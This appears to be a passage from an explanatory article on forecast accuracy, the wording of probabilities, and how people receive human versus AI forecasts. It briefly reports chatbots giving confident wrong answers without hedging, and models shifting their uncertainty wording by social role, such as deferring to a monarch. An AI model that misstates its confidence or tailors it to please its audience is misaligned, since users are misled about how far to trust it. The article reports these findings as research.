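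The July parity result is about systems like Cassi's, which look up current information and combine several models. An assistant with search switched off is much more like the models that Li and colleagues tested. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, but a newer model without search would still lack live data.

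In Li and colleagues' study, the Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.166 on 115 weather questions and between 0.195 and 0.208 on 243 sports questions, though one model answered fewer. The weather scores don't establish that the models were good at forecasting the weather. If only 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", someone who always said 15% would score 0.128 without knowing anything about any particular day.

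The assistant can likewise offer little more than the usual rate of rain in Lisbon for the time of year, although a user planning months ahead could hardly do better.

Looking up the answer helps most when a match has already finished. In the later Polymarket questions, Claude Opus's forecasts separated events into groups whose frequencies typically differed from the overall rate by about 18 percentage points (the square root of its resolution). If a team wins 70% of its matches, looking up a result moves the probability from 70% to either 0% or 100%, a typical change of about 46 points (the root mean square). Even a superforecaster couldn't make up for that difference through skill alone.

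## How human and AI forecasts are worded, and how people receive them

Readers can't tell from a bare "70%" how good the forecaster is or whether the forecaster looked anything up. They have to judge that from whatever else the forecaster provides, which varies widely. The table describes typical practice.

| Forecaster | Precision | Reasons and sources | Updates | Track record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
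| Weather service | A percentage, often a multiple of 10 | Usually none in an app | At least daily | New outcomes to check every day |
| Intelligence analyst | Usually a phrase from an official scale | Reasons in the text, but sources often secret | When the agency issues a new assessment | Rarely public |
| Superforecaster | A whole percentage | Often a written explanation | As news arrives | Scores over many questions |
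| Specialised AI forecaster | A percentage, sometimes with a decimal | Written reasons and links | Whenever someone runs it again | Scores in tournaments and on benchmarks |
| Chatbot without live data | A word, a number or no uncertainty statement | Reasons from memory, no current sources | None, since asking again adds no information | None that the user can see |

The date of the evidence behind a forecast matters as much as the probability given. Weather app users can assume that the forecast is recent, but a chatbot's evidence about last night's match ends at its training cutoff, and the reply may not mention that. Chatbots may not signal doubt in other ways either. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked several of them to identify news articles from short extracts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT got 67% wrong, hedged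 in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

### One AI forecaster's report

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes trying a specialised system from the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it answered 7%, cited 212 sources and gave four reasons:

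- More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research have failed.
- The project expects to need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use.
- Few people may bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and air cleaning is expensive to install.
- The US doesn't routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to show that the rate has halved.

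A reader can use the reasons to disagree with part of the forecast. For example, the last reason concerns whether anyone could confirm the result, so a reader who only cares whether people will catch fewer colds could ignore it and settle on a higher probability.

The sources are harder to use, because reading 212 of them at a minute each would take three and a half hours. A long list may mostly reassure readers, as links did for the Copilot users who trusted answers more when they included links but rarely opened them.

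Alexander also asked a second AI forecaster, Preseen, which answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10% depending on how she read the question. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since the two AI systems may have read the same pages and relied on similar models. The outcome in 2040 will hardly help to choose between the forecasts, because if the true chance is 7%, forecasting 8.8% adds only 0.0003 to the expected Brier score.

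Other AI forecasters also publish their reasoning. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed people whose bots had won prizes in a forecasting tournament where each bot posts a rationale with its forecast. One bot gave a 90% probability to the answer "29 cities" after loading the relevant web page and counting 29 dots in an image of the page, which a reader could check in a minute.

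A forecast also needs updating as news arrives. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system that stores its probability with a written summary of the evidence and revises both after each research step. This should make it easier to see which finding changed the probability. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models typically revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently.

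### What rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report gave the plan "a fair chance", which President Kennedy took to mean that the odds were favourable. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) use this story to introduce a different problem with vague wording, which is that even a reader who understands a phrase perfectly learns only a range of probabilities, when the forecaster may have had a more precise estimate.

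To measure the loss, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal ranges, for example, 70% and 95% both become 83%. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

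| Format | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seven phrases on the 2015 US intelligence scale | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 0.2% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence (three ranges) | 3.6% | 11.0% | 54.7% |
| "We assess" or "we judge" (two ranges) | 9.9% | 30.1% | 141.7% |

Every loss except the 0.2% loss is statistically significant. The best forecasters lost the most, which suggests that they could distinguish, for example, 75% from 85%.

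The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their scores were already so good (the median was 0.032). If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance, rounding to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal ranges, adds 0.0026 to an expected score of 0.0196, an increase of 13%. Rounding a correct 45% to 50% adds almost the same amount, 0.0025, but the expected score is already 0.2475, so the increase is only 1%. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped across the whole scale, so extreme forecasts made the losses larger, but rounding would have hurt accuracy even without them.

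The study rounded numerical forecasts instead of asking people to forecast in words, so it doesn't measure the further loss when readers interpret a word differently from the writer. It also can't show whether precision helps with a question like Alexander's about 2040, because volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed.

### How precise a chatbot should be

Extra digits in a probability help only if they reflect information the forecaster has. Rounding forecasts to seven ranges hardly affected the untrained forecasters' accuracy, and a chatbot without live data often has even less information about a particular event than they did.

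We can estimate what rounding would cost it. If forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread, rounding them to the midpoints of ranges of width $w$ adds on average

$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

to the Brier score.

| Rounding | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| To the nearest 1% | 0.00001 |
| To the nearest 10% | 0.0008 |
| To three equal ranges | 0.0093 |
| To two equal ranges | 0.0208 |

Miscalibration worsened Claude Opus's score by 0.012 on the later Polymarket questions, which it answered from memory. Rounding its forecasts to the nearest 10% would worsen the score by about a fourteenth as much, so such a model gains almost nothing by writing "73%" instead of "70%". Reducing every forecast to "likely" or "unlikely" would worsen the score more than miscalibration did. A round number is therefore a reasonable compromise for a model without live data, except near the ends of the scale, where rounding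 to the nearest 10% would turn a 2% chance into 0%.

Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that listeners treat multiples of five as approximate and a number such as 52 as exact, which is another reason round numbers suit the evidence. Forecasters seem to follow the same convention, since about three quarters of the forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were multiples of five. A chatbot's "about 70%" sounds more like an estimate than "73% chance that they won", which suggests a calculation.

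Ulmer and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between how often percentages appear in collections of text and how often models give them as confidence values. Some round numbers, such as "70%", may therefore reflect how often they appear in the training text rather than a judgment that the evidence is imprecise.

Friedman and colleagues expect people to find it easier to give precise probabilities for present and past facts than for the future, where more can change. For a model without live data, the result of a match is no easier to estimate after the match ends than before.

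### The argument for humanlike doubt

Ulmer and colleagues argue that language models should express doubt more as people do, which they call "anthropomimetic" (human-imitating) uncertainty. Their reason is that users talk to chatbots in ordinary conversation and tend to treat them as human. Individual people use words of doubt fairly consistently, so a listener can learn what probability a colleague means by "probably". If the probability behind a chatbot's "probably" changes with the conversation, its users can't learn what it means.

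To test for such changes, the researchers gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also varied widely between roles, with errors of up to 44%. In some cases, models worded their right answers more confidently than their wrong ones, and in others they did the reverse.

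The researchers want a model to use similar expressions for similarly likely events, explain why it is unsure and adapt its wording to the user. They defend vague words because these can show that a probability is imprecise, whereas a number may look more objective than it is. They do not want chatbots to seem more human, but they think people will humanise them anyway and hope that familiar expressions of doubt will limit the harm.

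People hedge for many reasons besides doubt. They may want to be polite, avoid blame or show deference to someone more senior. The role-play experiment suggests that models have already picked up some of this, since they expressed more uncertainty about the same trivia when speaking to a monarch. Developers who want models to be as consistent as human speakers would have to keep them from also learning to hedge for social reasons.

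Adapting to each user can also make a chatbot's wording inconsistent. Suppose it writes "probably" for 60% to one user and for 80% to another, because that is how each reads the word. Both will understand it, but someone who reads both conversations won't know which probability it means in each. Ulmer and colleagues treat the choice between words and numbers as unsettled, partly because it depends on how developers balance adaptation and consistency.

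### The case for numbers

The main argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that other people can check them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock complains in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that vague phrases such as "a distinct possibility" let a forecaster avoid commitment. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that researchers generally need numerical probabilities to measure accuracy. A chatbot that only writes "probably" could be badly calibrated without anyone being able to show it.

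Listeners also tend to prefer numbers, even though speakers tend to prefer words, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review. Numbers can also express rough estimates. A reader can still compare "somewhere between 60% and 80%" with a bookmaker's odds.

The words around a number also affect how people receive it. In a study that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people found impersonal statements such as "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy, and personal ones such as "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. This is a reason for a model that hasn't seen the result to avoid the impersonal version, which people trust more even though the evidence behind it is no better.

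The two positions are compatible in practice. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to words rather than replacing the words, and Ulmer and colleagues want models to give reasons for their doubt. A model could do both by saying, "I haven't seen the result, but they were much the stronger side last season, so I'd say about 70%."

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People's response to a forecast can also depend on whether they think a person or a machine made it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) called people's reluctance to use algorithms that forecast better than humans "algorithm aversion". In five studies, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the algorithm's or a human's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they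 had seen it outperform the human. In one setting, the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error as the algorithm, according to the extract in *[Link] Algorithm aversion*.

People's aversion to algorithms can be reduced. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) later reported the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises the effect by saying that people are more willing to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm, and notes that experts are less inclined to do so. The findings can both be right, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the aversion after people had watched an algorithm make mistakes. A new chatbot user may therefore favour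 its scores at first and become averse to them after a few are wrong.

Dietvorst and Bharti offer another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each additional unit of error bothered people less than the one before. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains that people will therefore accept a higher risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one.

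If someone's annoyance grows more slowly as errors get larger, they can prefer the worse forecaster. Suppose a person is equally likely to predict tomorrow's rainfall exactly or to be 8 mm out, while an algorithm is always 3 mm out. The person's average error is larger, at 4 mm. But if annoyance is modelled as the square root of the error, the person causes less annoyance on average, about 1.4 compared with 1.7 for the algorithm.

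| How the error counts | Person's average | Algorithm's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In millimetres | 4 | 3 |
| Squared, as in the Brier score | 32 | 9 |
| Square root | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The algorithm does better on the first two measures and worse on the third. A preference for forecasts that can turn out exactly right could also make "They won" more attractive than "70%". Dietvorst and Bharti's result doesn't establish this, and *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) suggests otherwise. It found that people preferred confident advisors but did not rate uncertain advice itself any worse. People may therefore respond better to an advisor who confidently says "There is a 70% chance" than to one who says "I'm not sure, but I think they won."

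### How much weight people give each source

In a 2026 forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people played a city manager as a university course assignment and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After a first forecast, they saw a number that supposedly came from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, and could revise their answer. The researchers had written all the advice in advance. The experiment's two methods of calculation rank the AI advisors differently.

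| Source | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Weight averaged by participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the three sources is uncertain. The order or the tasks could also have produced the differences, because all participants saw the sources in the same order, with different tasks, and learned the outcome after each round. The clearest result is that participants gave considerable weight to all three sources.

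To test whether people would make an effort to get the personal AI's advice, later rounds required them to type a code within a few seconds to see it. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character one, and 20 of the 69 people never obtained it. Some of the drop came from failed attempts, and the tasks changed along with the codes. Still, many people did not try even when the code was short, so users who read a hedge may not look up the score.

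### The same forecasts under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of a source by changing only its label. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people the same 24 records, each a series of eight successes and failures, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants believed that the records came from an AI system's stock forecasts, others from a human's stock forecasts, and others from rolls of dice.

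People were more willing to count on the next outcome after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one, by 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was significant in a more detailed statistical model but not in a simple test. Participants seem to have treated past success as a sign of skill almost as much for AI as for humans.

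Participants then chose between an AI and a human record for one last round. About 82% of those who had judged human records or dice chose AI, but only 57% of those who had judged AI records did. This pattern fits algorithm aversion, since the people who had judged AI records had seen AI forecasts fail many times. A wish for variety is a less likely explanation, because people who had judged human records chose AI no more often than people who had judged dice.

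Participants in other label experiments mostly favoured humans. University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study by Stradi and Verdickt in which 3,600 Americans saw stock market predictions from human analysts, AI or both together. They preferred the human analysts, though people who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated the same AI-style advice about half a standard deviation better with an "Expert" label than with none. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) also trusted online comments more with a "Human" label than with an "AI" one.

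None of these experiments presented the same "70%" to some people as a human's forecast and to others as an AI system's. Preferences stated in surveys are also a poor guide to what people do. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people's preferred source of geopolitical forecasts did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

People's prior beliefs may matter more than the label. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, one stated before an AI recommendation and one after, without telling participants how the AI produced it. Participants hardly changed their beliefs when the recommendation confirmed an extreme belief. They changed them more when it contradicted an extreme belief than when they had started near the middle.

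If Kovach and colleagues' result applies to chatbots, an unsupported "they probably lost" could shift a confident fan further than an undecided one. A fixed level of trust would produce the reverse. Suppose a fan thinks a chatbot is three times as likely to say "they lost" when the team lost as when it won. Hearing "they lost" should lower the fan's confidence in a win to 25% if it started at 50%, but only to 86% if it started at 95%.

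### Forecasting with an AI assistant

People can also use an AI system to improve their own forecasts. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested two assistants in the experiment in which an assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. One was designed to forecast like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both improved people's forecasts. Its 2024 preprint reports that, without one unusual question out of six, accuracy improved by 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

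The deliberately poor advice was surprisingly helpful. Participants may have discounted its exaggerated numbers and kept its useful arguments. But the comparison group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions, so some of the gain could come from the more capable model's knowledge rather than its probabilities.
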